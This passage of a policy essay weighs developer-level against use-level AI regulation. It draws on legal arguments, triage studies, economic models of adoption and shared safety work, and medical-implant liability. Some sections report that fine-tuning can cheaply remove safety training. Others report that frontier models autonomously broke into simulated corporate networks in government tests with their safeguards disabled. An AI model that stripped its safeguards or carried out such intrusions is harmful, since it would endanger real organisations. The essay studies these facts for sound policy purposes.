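The United States does regulate motors by horsepower. Since 1997 many industrial motors have had to meet minimum energy efficiency levels that vary with their power. A motor wastes electricity whatever machine it drives, so regulators don't need to know what it is used for. Ng's comparison works for dangers that arise only when someone builds the motor into something else, but it works less well for bad medical advice, which can come from a fault in the model itself.

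Matt Perault makes a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), written for a16z, a venture-capital firm with a financial interest in the outcome because it invests in AI companies. He argues that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no special rules for making hammers. Lawmakers likewise did not regulate the protocols behind websites and email, but held people responsible for how they used them. Perault adds that rules on models would burden start-ups, which can't afford dozens of lawyers, and would not change whether a fraudster is guilty.

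Comparing a model to a hammer works well for fraud, where somebody decided to do harm. The comparison is less useful when a model confuses two drugs, because nobody chose that error. A hammer's maker also isn't involved when someone uses it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers handles every request.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is safe usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including those for honest businesses. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites are a better defence.

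Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. Many developers also block all nude images, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trade-off is worthwhile, though they would not accept a ban on emails. The deciding factor seems to be how much legitimate use a refusal would prevent.

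Narayanan and Kapoor also say that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying on flawed medical or legal advice. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use. Because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions like this one, they are closer to O'Keefe's position than their title suggests.

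The most detailed argument is in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a conference on computer science and law. One co-author works at Microsoft Research. The paper begins with programs built for a single task. Programs for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help to make decisions about people and raise similar worries about fairness, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix code, which raise quite different worries.

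A rule on the model can't account for most of what makes each use risky. It can be based on technical features, such as the computing used in training, but these are often a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." On their view, breadth of use is a reason not to regulate the model, the reverse of the linking premise.

They therefore recommend regulating uses and their effects. They would accept rules on the technology only if a rule on uses is impractical, the risk is severe and plausibly comes from the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They still say that developers should not escape responsibility for harm further down the supply chain. Their objection is strong against a law based on whether a model is "safe" for everything, but much weaker against a duty to warn customers before changing the model, because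 the warning would help both a lender and a publisher of children's stories.

### Who controls what

The case for regulating use assumes that someone other than the developer chooses the use. How far that is true depends on how the developer supplies the model.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the use? | Who can see it? | Who can change the model? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant run by the developer | Users, within what the developer offers and allows | The user and the developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone |
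| Programming interface | The product's maker and its users, within the developer's terms | The product's maker; the developer receives the requests but little context | The developer; customers only as far as it lets them fine-tune | The developer, for any customer |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs that copy | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, once others have copies |

With an assistant such as ChatGPT, the company that trains the model also runs the product. Someone might ask it for a recipe, then about chest pain, then for help with a tax form. No hospital or accountant takes part, so there may be no separate deployer. The conversation also spans several sectors, so it is unclear which regulator would oversee it.

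Sometimes the developer chooses the use, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it launched ChatGPT Health, which offers advice on how urgently to see a clinician. OpenAI's own health benchmark already included emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department.

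Those 64 responses came from only four written cases, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned a worsening asthma attack. The product made no such error in another 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as strokes. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general. But OpenAI could have tested for the asthma fault before launch, and it can't argue that someone else chose the use.

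A rule on uses could still cover this product, because OpenAI is its deployer. Regulating uses is a different policy from leaving developers alone, though people often present the two together. Ng's proposal would bind some developers, since Ng wants more transparency from a generative AI company that chats with 100 million people than from a research project with 100 users.

A programming interface lets another company's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A bank can build loan software this way without having a copy of the model. The bank chooses the use, although the developer's terms may forbid some uses. The developer receives the bank's requests, though a contract may limit what it can keep or read. It might see an applicant's income but never learn whether the bank granted the loan.

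Even this partial view helps against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more about a customer's intentions than a single request does. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it.

The bank also depends on the developer's updates. If an update breaks the bank's program, the bank may be unable to reverse the effect, as *AI Supply Chains* explains. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, add that AI systems tend to get worse without giving the error that ordinary software might, and that companies can't go back to a combination of parts that worked.

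The case for regulating use is strongest for models with downloadable weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers to keep patients' records in the building, and the developer may not know that the hospital has it. But the developer's tests before release also matter more for these models, because later corrections won't automatically reach the copies. Many customers of open models instead buy access from a hosting company, which can see requests and cut off a customer even though it did not train the model.

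A single product can combine several of these arrangements. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employer's mental health chatbot. A worker types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes the reply. The employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Each supplier can usually see only its own part, so none of them chose this result, and its cause would be hard to find.

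Neumann and Singh also note that AI agents can decide which outside services to call while they work. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a trip chooses the goal but not every use the agent makes of a model along the way, so users, too, only partly choose the uses.

### One model in three places

Suppose a developer supplies the same model in all three ways. A bank uses the programming interface to assess loans. A hospital downloads the weights to sort emergency patients. A fifteen-year-old uses the developer's assistant as a maths tutor.

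In the loan example, the developer could write a thousand imaginary applications, change only the applicants' names, and check whether the model's recommendations changed. That test could reveal a bias that every lender using the model would otherwise inherit. But the developer couldn't find out how the model would treat this bank's applicants, because it doesn't have their records and doesn't know the bank's cut-off or how often loan officers will overrule the recommendations. The bank can try the model on its past applications, although it won't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

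US lenders also have to tell people why they refused them credit. *AI Supply Chains* reports theory and experiments in which explanations became less faithful as the supply chain grew longer and wider. The bank could therefore give reasons in good faith that had little to do with the decision. The paper also found that making the original model meet certain fairness standards changes the trade-off between fairness and performance for companies that fine-tune it, even if they define fairness differently. The developer may therefore have influenced the bank's lending without considering loans at all.

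The developer could test the model on written cases like the asthma attack, but not on the hospital's own patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the urgency levels chosen by seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, with those that doctors had given 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The two best models agreed with the doctors in 61.7% of cases. A developer without access to those records could not have run this test.

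The hospital also decides what information the model gets. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs to their written cases, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, but its accuracy on emergencies did not improve.

The choice of model matters too. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three assistants on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. A hospital could use such results to pick the best of the three, but only the developers could improve all of them.

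Neither party's testing could cover everything. In a statement quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA warns that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical."

For the tutor, the developer could test before release whether the model explains algebra correctly, and whether it gives a hint when a student asks for one or hands over the answer. The developer can't know whether a given question is homework, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, or whether the student will understand more by the end of term. The bank and the hospital have staff and records that could supply such information, but the student's family probably doesn't. Private tutors in Britain and the United States need no licence, so there is no obvious sectoral regulator. The developer could study students' progress after release, and hardly anyone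 else could do so on the same scale.

The model has the same number of uses in all three places, but the developer's share of responsibility should differ because the bank and the hospital can do some of the checking themselves.

### When someone modifies the model

The hospital might fine-tune its copy on old triage notes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training cost and can cheaply undo a model's safety training. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken the safeguards. A law that binds only the original developer could fail to cover any of these changes.

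But rules that treat everyone who modifies a model as a developer would cover a very large number of people, including students and start-ups as well as large companies. The website Hugging Face alone hosts more than 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. There are also few verified cases of harm from modified models, though this may be because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

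*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* recommends starting with voluntary guidance and with rules that make the original developer allow for likely modifications. If those prove insufficient, a modifier would take on duties only when the original model was already under regulation and one of two further conditions held:

- The modifier knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
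- The modifier had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, for example because the developer had warned against it.

The modifier would then have to register with a regulator and show either that the change had not raised the risk too far or that new safeguards had dealt with it. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal test for modifiers.)

The proposal seems about right for the clear cases. A company that removed a model's refusals to help with chemical weapons would take on duties. A hospital that taught the model its local triage scale would be responsible for the model's triage, but not for everything else the model can do. The hospital also shouldn't have to describe training data it has never seen, and the proposal would let those who modify a model add to the developer's documents instead of writing their own.

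A hospital that damages the safeguards by accident is a harder case, because it may have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong. A duty to rerun the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning would catch some of these accidents, if the developer supplied the tests.

When harm occurs, someone has to work out who caused it. Under US product liability law, the maker of a component is broadly liable if the component itself was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues note that this rule depends on the component being separable from the product. An engineer can take the motor out of a blender and test it, but fine-tuning changes the model itself.

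A court could partly get around this by giving the same medical case to the original model and the modified one. If both misjudge the asthma attack, the fault probably predates the hospital's changes. That comparison requires a working copy of the original. Anyone can keep one if the developer has published the weights, but a developer may stop offering a hosted version before a lawsuit reaches trial.

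### Responsibility without access

The main difficulty with regulating only use is that deployers may be unable to detect or correct a model's faults. The FDA faces this problem with medical devices that contain other companies' models. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper issued for comment that sets no policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the approach in the discussion paper would require the device's manufacturer to evaluate the finished device but would not require anyone to evaluate the underlying model separately.

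This makes sense because patients encounter the device rather than the model. But the manufacturer may know little about the model inside. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), notes that the model can determine when the device refuses a request, while the manufacturer has limited access to proprietary information about the model. A change may also start with the model's developer, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out.

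The FDA asks whether developers might voluntarily give it confidential files on their models. With the developer's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file when applying for approval. That would inform the regulator without exposing trade secrets. But a developer could decline, and the manufacturer would then be no better informed.

Small companies are in the weakest position. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some customer-facing firms will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A large bank may be able to negotiate a contract that requires notice of updates, but a village clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms.

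Some faults are too rare for one deployer to notice. Suppose a model misjudges one patient in 10,000, and each hospital sees 40,000 patients a year. Each hospital would have about four such cases a year, which staff could easily mistake for unrelated errors. Across 500 hospitals there would be about 2,000 cases, enough to reveal a pattern if someone collected them. The developer is well placed to do that, but it won't hear about the cases unless hospitals report them.

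Deployers can still test a product on their own records, keep a person in charge of serious decisions and switch to another model. Liability for harm would also give them a reason to demand better information. How much safety work each party then does, however, depends on its incentives.

A law on the use of AI models could include a few duties for developers. It could require them to warn customers before an update, keep the old version available for a time, disclose known weaknesses and respond to reports of faults. Developers could do all of this without foreseeing every use. These duties would be sectoral rules if developers owed them only to makers of medical products, but model-layer rules if developers owed them to every customer. People who accept the case for regulating use could consistently support such model-layer rules.

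The developer's control over the model justifies such duties, and that control has little to do with how many uses the model has. If a company sold access to a model that only reads chest X-rays and ran it on its own computers, a hospital that relied on it would still need to know about its weaknesses and hear about updates in advance.

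## What do economic models say about where to place the rules?

A rule on an AI model's developer can change how carefully a hospital checks its own software, and a rule on the hospital can change how much the developer spends on safety. Economists study such effects with formal models, using what each party stands to gain and lose to work out what it will do under different rules. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) compares a single rule for every sector with rules that vary by sector. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) compares rules on developers with rules on the companies that adapt their models.

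### When should each sector adopt?

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology works in every sector and improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, the sectors that can go back to the old technology do so, but some can't. For example, schools that have built their teaching around language models may be unable to remove them even if the models harm learning.

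At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely ever to happen, so waiting has some value. The best plan is for sectors to adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least harm.

A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the risk of getting trapped:

Q − Q₀ > μλη [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)Q/(ρ − g)]

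The symbols have the following meanings, with values from an example in the paper:

- Q is the quality of the new technology, which in this example equals the yearly output of a sector that uses it. Q₀ is the same for the old technology.
- μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen (0.2 at the start).
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one (0.05, for an average wait of 20 years).
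- η is the probability that a sector can't switch back (0.5).
- δ is the yearly damage to society from a trapped sector, as a multiple of Q (between 1 and 5).
- ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future (0.04).
- g is the yearly growth of Q (0.026), and g₀ is the growth of Q₀ (0.02).

The left side of the inequality is the extra output from switching. The right side is the chance of getting trapped this year multiplied by the losses that would follow. A trapped sector loses the output of the old technology and does more damage than its own output is worth.

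Firms make the same comparison, but they replace δ with γ, the part of the damage that they bear themselves. When γ is smaller than δ, they switch too early. A yearly tax on using the new technology corrects this if it equals the difference between the two calculations:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g)

Suppose that a trapped social media sector would do damage of 5 to society, of which the companies would bear 1. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation as a harm that might be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. Suppose also that banking would do damage of 2, of which the banks would bear 1.5. (These four numbers are only illustrations.)

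In the first year, the chance of a disaster is about 1% (μλ), and the chance of a disaster that also traps a given sector is half that, or 0.5%. The damage then continues every year, growing at 2.6% while society discounts it at 4%, so the total is worth about 71 times the first year's damage. The social media companies ignore 4 of their 5 units of damage, so their tax is 0.005 × 4 × 71.4, or about 1.43Q. The banks ignore only 0.5 units, so their tax is about 0.18Q.

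A tax of 1.43Q is more than the sector's entire output, so no social media company would adopt the technology yet. The tax falls over time, however, as quiet years make a disaster less likely. Solving the inequality for both sectors gives these starting dates, as long as no disaster happens first:

| Sector | Social damage | Private damage | First-year tax | Start without a tax | Best start for society |
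|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 5 | 1 | 1.43Q | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| Banking | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18Q | Year 24 | Year 29 |

Without a tax, both sectors start too early, and they also start in the wrong order.

### One tax for every sector

Now suppose the government has to charge every sector the same tax. A higher rate delays both sectors, but whatever the rate, the social media companies start before the banks or, at best, at the same time. The tax takes the same amount from a bank as from a social media company, so they differ only in the damage they expect to bear themselves, which is lower for the social media companies.

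If the two sectors are the same size, the best uniform tax delays adoption in both for about 37 and a half years. The banks then adopt the technology almost nine years too late, and the social media companies adopt it more than five years too early.

A uniform tax is enough when the sectors with the highest social damage also have the highest private damage. If the social media companies bore 3 of their 5 units of damage, the banks would adopt first under a uniform tax, as they should. The government could then adjust the single rate to suit each sector that should adopt next. Acemoglu and Lensman state a more general condition in their online appendix, that a uniform tax can achieve the best result only if sectors would adopt in the right order without it.

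When a company is liable for the harm it causes, its private damage is closer to the social damage, so the tax it should pay is smaller. A hospital that faces malpractice suits already bears some of the cost of its mistakes, while a platform that spreads false stories may bear very little, so a uniform rule is likely to fit the two badly. Acemoglu and Lensman don't measure damages in real sectors, so their model can't show how poor the fit would be.

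Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a temporary ban, which they call a regulatory sandbox, though that term usually means a scheme in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Sectors with social damage above some threshold can't use the new technology until a set date, while the rest can use it freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation.

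In the example, banning use of the technology in social media until year 43 would make that sector start on its best date, but the banks would still start five years early. Adding a uniform tax at the banks' rate would delay them until year 29, their best date. The regulator would need less information than it would to set a separate tax for each sector, because it would only have to identify the most harmful sectors. But the rules would no longer be the same for everyone, since the ban would apply only to some sectors.

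### How far to trust the result

The numbers in the example are illustrative, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% probability of disaster by doubling experts' median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters, and they simply assumed that half of sectors would be unable to switch back. The tax is also very sensitive to how fast the new technology improves. The first-year tax on social media is 1.43Q if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, but 10Q if it improves by 3.8%, the other rate they try.

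Faster improvement also makes the best pace of adoption slower. Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%. This result depends on the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, which may be realistic for cyberattacks. If damage instead stays constant as the technology improves, faster growth favours faster adoption.

A more serious objection is that the model assumes people learn about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that quick adoption can be better if harms come to light only in real use.

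Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 30% chance it also does damage of 4 in each, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Adopting it everywhere now produces an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case society gets a benefit of 1 in the second period. That adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the total expected gain is 0.43.

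This works only if everyone can stop using the AI when the harm appears. If nobody can stop, Gans finds that a regulator inclined to adopt AI should go more slowly, because it may be unable to end the damage, while a regulator inclined against AI may still want some early use to learn from, unless it is very pessimistic.

Who should look for a harm also depends on how people learn about it. Gans points out that tests before release can't show how people will change their behaviour, for example whether students will lose motivation when AI makes their work harder to assess. Schools would have to observe and report that.

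Acemoglu and Lensman's result also counts against only some model-layer rules. A tax on every sale of access to a model would work much like their uniform tax, because the developer would probably pass it on to banks and social media companies alike. A duty to fix dangerous faults could instead reduce the damage itself, δ. Their model leaves this out, since nobody in it can make the technology safer or choose to use it more carefully. They say faster adoption could become optimal if regulation could prevent misuse. In their abstract, they call sector-independent regulation "helpful but generally not sufficient", which is a reason to keep a general rule and add sectoral ones.

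### When two companies share the safety work

Laufer and colleagues study how an AI developer and a "domain specialist" divide the work of making a product safe. The specialist adapts the developer's model to one field, for example by turning it into medical software. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two share.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then raises safety to some level x, and the specialist raises it further to a final level y. Either company can pull out, in which case neither earns anything.

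In the simplest version, safety is all that matters to customers. With costs and revenue set to 1 and an equal split, the payoffs are:

Developer: y/2 − x²

Specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose there are no rules. The specialist earns half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Once it has added an amount a, adding a little more costs 2a per unit, so it stops when 2a = 0.5, at a = 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer's calculation is the same, so it also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

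Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, below the product's current safety level of 0.5. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4. It then earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than pulling out. The developer collects half of the revenue at no cost and earns 0.20, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

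Without the floor, the developer would not have gained from this, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125. The floor guarantees that the specialist will do the work. Similarly, if a law sets a maximum error rate for medical software, a model's developer might leave the model's drug-name errors for the software company to fix.

The table compares several rules, all with an equal split:

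| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.187 | 0.200 |
| Developer 0.275, specialist 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
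| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a floor on the specialist backfires only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower floor doesn't give the developer enough reason to stop contributing. A floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because it requires at least as much as the companies would have provided without it. The model therefore counts against weak rules on use but not against strict ones. Under a strict floor of 0.6, however, the specialist earns nothing, because the developer contributes just enough to keep it from pulling out.

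Floors of 0.275 for the developer and 0.55 for the specialist raise safety to 0.55 and increase both companies' earnings from 0.1875 to about 0.199. Without the floors, both companies do too little safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it. This is why they can earn more when the law makes them spend more. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, developers and application sectors underinvest for much the same reason.

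The companies could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. Suppose they agree to contribute 0.5 each, and the developer does so. If the specialist also contributes 0.5, it earns 0.25. If it contributes its usual 0.25, it earns 0.3125, and the developer is left with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it won't contribute 0.5. A legal floor makes the promise credible. A contract could do the same if a court could measure how safe the product was, but that may be hard for an AI product.

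Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why some companies ask for regulation. (A large company might also ask for it because the costs would hurt smaller rivals more.)

### What the game leaves out

The example fixes the split at half each, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the floors. If the companies choose the split that maximises their combined earnings, they can respond to a floor of 0.4 by giving the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. The developer then has no reason to stop investing, and safety stays at 0.5. With this bargain, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.5 reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues work through a floor of 0.49, where the companies give the developer about 88% of the revenue and safety falls to 0.49.

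They also prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist will reduce safety. The effect is larger when the developer gets more of the revenue, and it also appears in a version of the game where customers care about performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists in different fields, a floor on the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the fields, while floors on both the developer and the specialists avoided the problem.

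The result depends more heavily on the assumption that safety is a single quantity that either company can add to. Some safety work fits this assumption. A developer can train a model not to confuse two drugs, or the software company can add a program that catches the confusion. Other work belongs to only one party. If the law requires a hospital to keep its patients' medication lists up to date, the developer can't respond by doing less of that work, because it never did any. A rule on use is therefore most likely to backfire when it sets a safety target for the finished product and the developer had been doing some of the work needed to meet it.

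The game also has only one developer. If there were several, a specialist could switch to a rival whose model needed less correction, so a developer that stopped investing might lose customers. This competition would make backfiring less likely, as long as specialists could tell which model was safer before building a product on it.

### Why the two models don't contradict each other

Acemoglu and Lensman favour rules that differ between sectors, while Laufer and colleagues favour minimum standards for both the developer and the specialist. The two models leave out different things, so their recommendations don't necessarily conflict.

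In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves without a developer, and the only decision is when each sector should start using it. Laufer and colleagues' game includes a developer and examines how much safety work each company should do, but it leaves out disasters that are worse in some sectors than in others. A government could draw on both by requiring developers to meet a minimum standard and setting stricter conditions, or a later start, for sectors where companies bear little of the harm they cause.

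The technology's breadth is not the reason for regulating it in either model. If firms bore all the damage they caused, Acemoglu and Lensman's tax would be zero in every sector, even though the technology would still work in all of them. The backfiring example has one developer and one specialist, so it applies equally to an AI model with a single use, such as reading X-rays. These results therefore give the linking premise little support.

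A technology used in 50 sectors has more places where private and social damage can diverge than a technology used in two, so a uniform tax is more likely to lead sectors to adopt it in the wrong order. In this respect, meeting the criterion of many different uses weakens the case for relying on one rule for all sectors.

### Medical implants

In Laufer and colleagues' game, a developer that pulls out earns nothing. A real developer might refuse to serve one risky sector and keep its other customers. Suppliers of materials for medical implants did this in the United States in the early 1990s, and Galasso and Luo measured the effects in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019).

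DuPont made polymers, the materials in plastics, for a wide range of industries. Vitek, which made jaw implants, used about five cents' worth of DuPont's material in each one, and DuPont earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants in total. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but fighting the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

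DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers withdrew too. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the main lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Patients' fears or implant makers' fear of lawsuits could have caused some of the fall. But foreign implant makers faced similar fears in the American market and cut back less. They could buy materials elsewhere more easily, which suggests that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. The suppliers' own patenting on polymers did not fall noticeably.

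A simple model in the paper explains both findings. Suppose that the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and that the supplier expects to lose an amount l to lawsuits on each unit. The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. With no lawsuits, it charges 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If l is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and only a quarter buy. If l is more than 1, no implant maker will pay enough to cover the expected loss, so the supplier stops selling to them. It still sells to carmakers and clothing companies, so it has almost as much reason as before to develop new materials.

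In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered over the following years, although Galasso and Luo did not try to estimate precisely how much of the recovery was due to the law. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants reaching patients.

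Galasso and Luo think the same could happen with other "general-purpose inputs", including AI. The danger is greatest when harms are hard to predict and many of the supplier's customers are small companies that a lawsuit would bankrupt. A developer that feared lawsuits over medical software could forbid medical uses in its terms and keep selling to everyone else. The more uses its model had, the less it would lose by giving up one. The wide range of uses is therefore a reason to be careful about making developers liable for everything their customers do.

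The comparison has limits. Implants brought in a negligible share of the suppliers' revenue, whereas medicine may be an important market for AI developers, and OpenAI has already launched a health product. DuPont also faced open-ended claims over devices it had not designed. A duty to test a model before release has a more predictable cost. It also applies however customers use the model, so a developer can't avoid it by turning hospitals away. The study is therefore much better evidence about liability for downstream products than about model-layer rules in general.

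Lawsuits against the makers of faulty devices had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its applications in other categories did not fall, and those in the affected category recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer.

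The two studies cover different events and measure innovation differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that liability works better when it falls on the company that can redesign the faulty part. With jaw implants, that company was Vitek rather than DuPont. With an AI model that confuses two drugs, it may well be the developer.

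## Which other properties of frontier models support rules on their developers?

Some reasons to put duties on AI developers don't depend on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, because they could also apply to a technology with only one use. Some models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A model can do harm before it has any customers. A fault in a model can reach every product that uses it, and a few developers might come to dominate the market.

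### Dangerous capabilities

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for rules based on the danger of foundation models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. A model might have such an ability without its developer intending or noticing it. Once many people were using the model, the developer could not reliably prevent misuse, and the ability could spread quickly to other models or through published weights. They wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, let outside experts examine the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards, and they also considered licences.

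In 2023 this was mostly a forecast. The group wrote that models at the time did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety, so its proposal covered models that *could* have them.

The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time by December 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

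The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. It then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

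In some ways the test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9 points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer with the public version could break into a real company. It is better evidence of what someone could attempt after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards. A regulator needs to know this when deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

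The evidence on biology is less direct. On the AI Security Institute's biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, and frontier models now score far higher. But the institute says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. It also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment failed, and has seen considerable progress on both. None of these tests measures how much a model raises the chance of an attack, which also depends on whether the attacker can get and handle the materials.

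A duty on users would do little against these dangers, because someone planning an attack will ignore it. The developer can test a model before outsiders have access to it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that developers are best placed to invent new safety methods, but their incentives don't match the public interest. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Such principles could prove as vague as the steamboat act of 1838. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how developers comply, so their plan will work only if governments can hire people able to judge the quality of tests.

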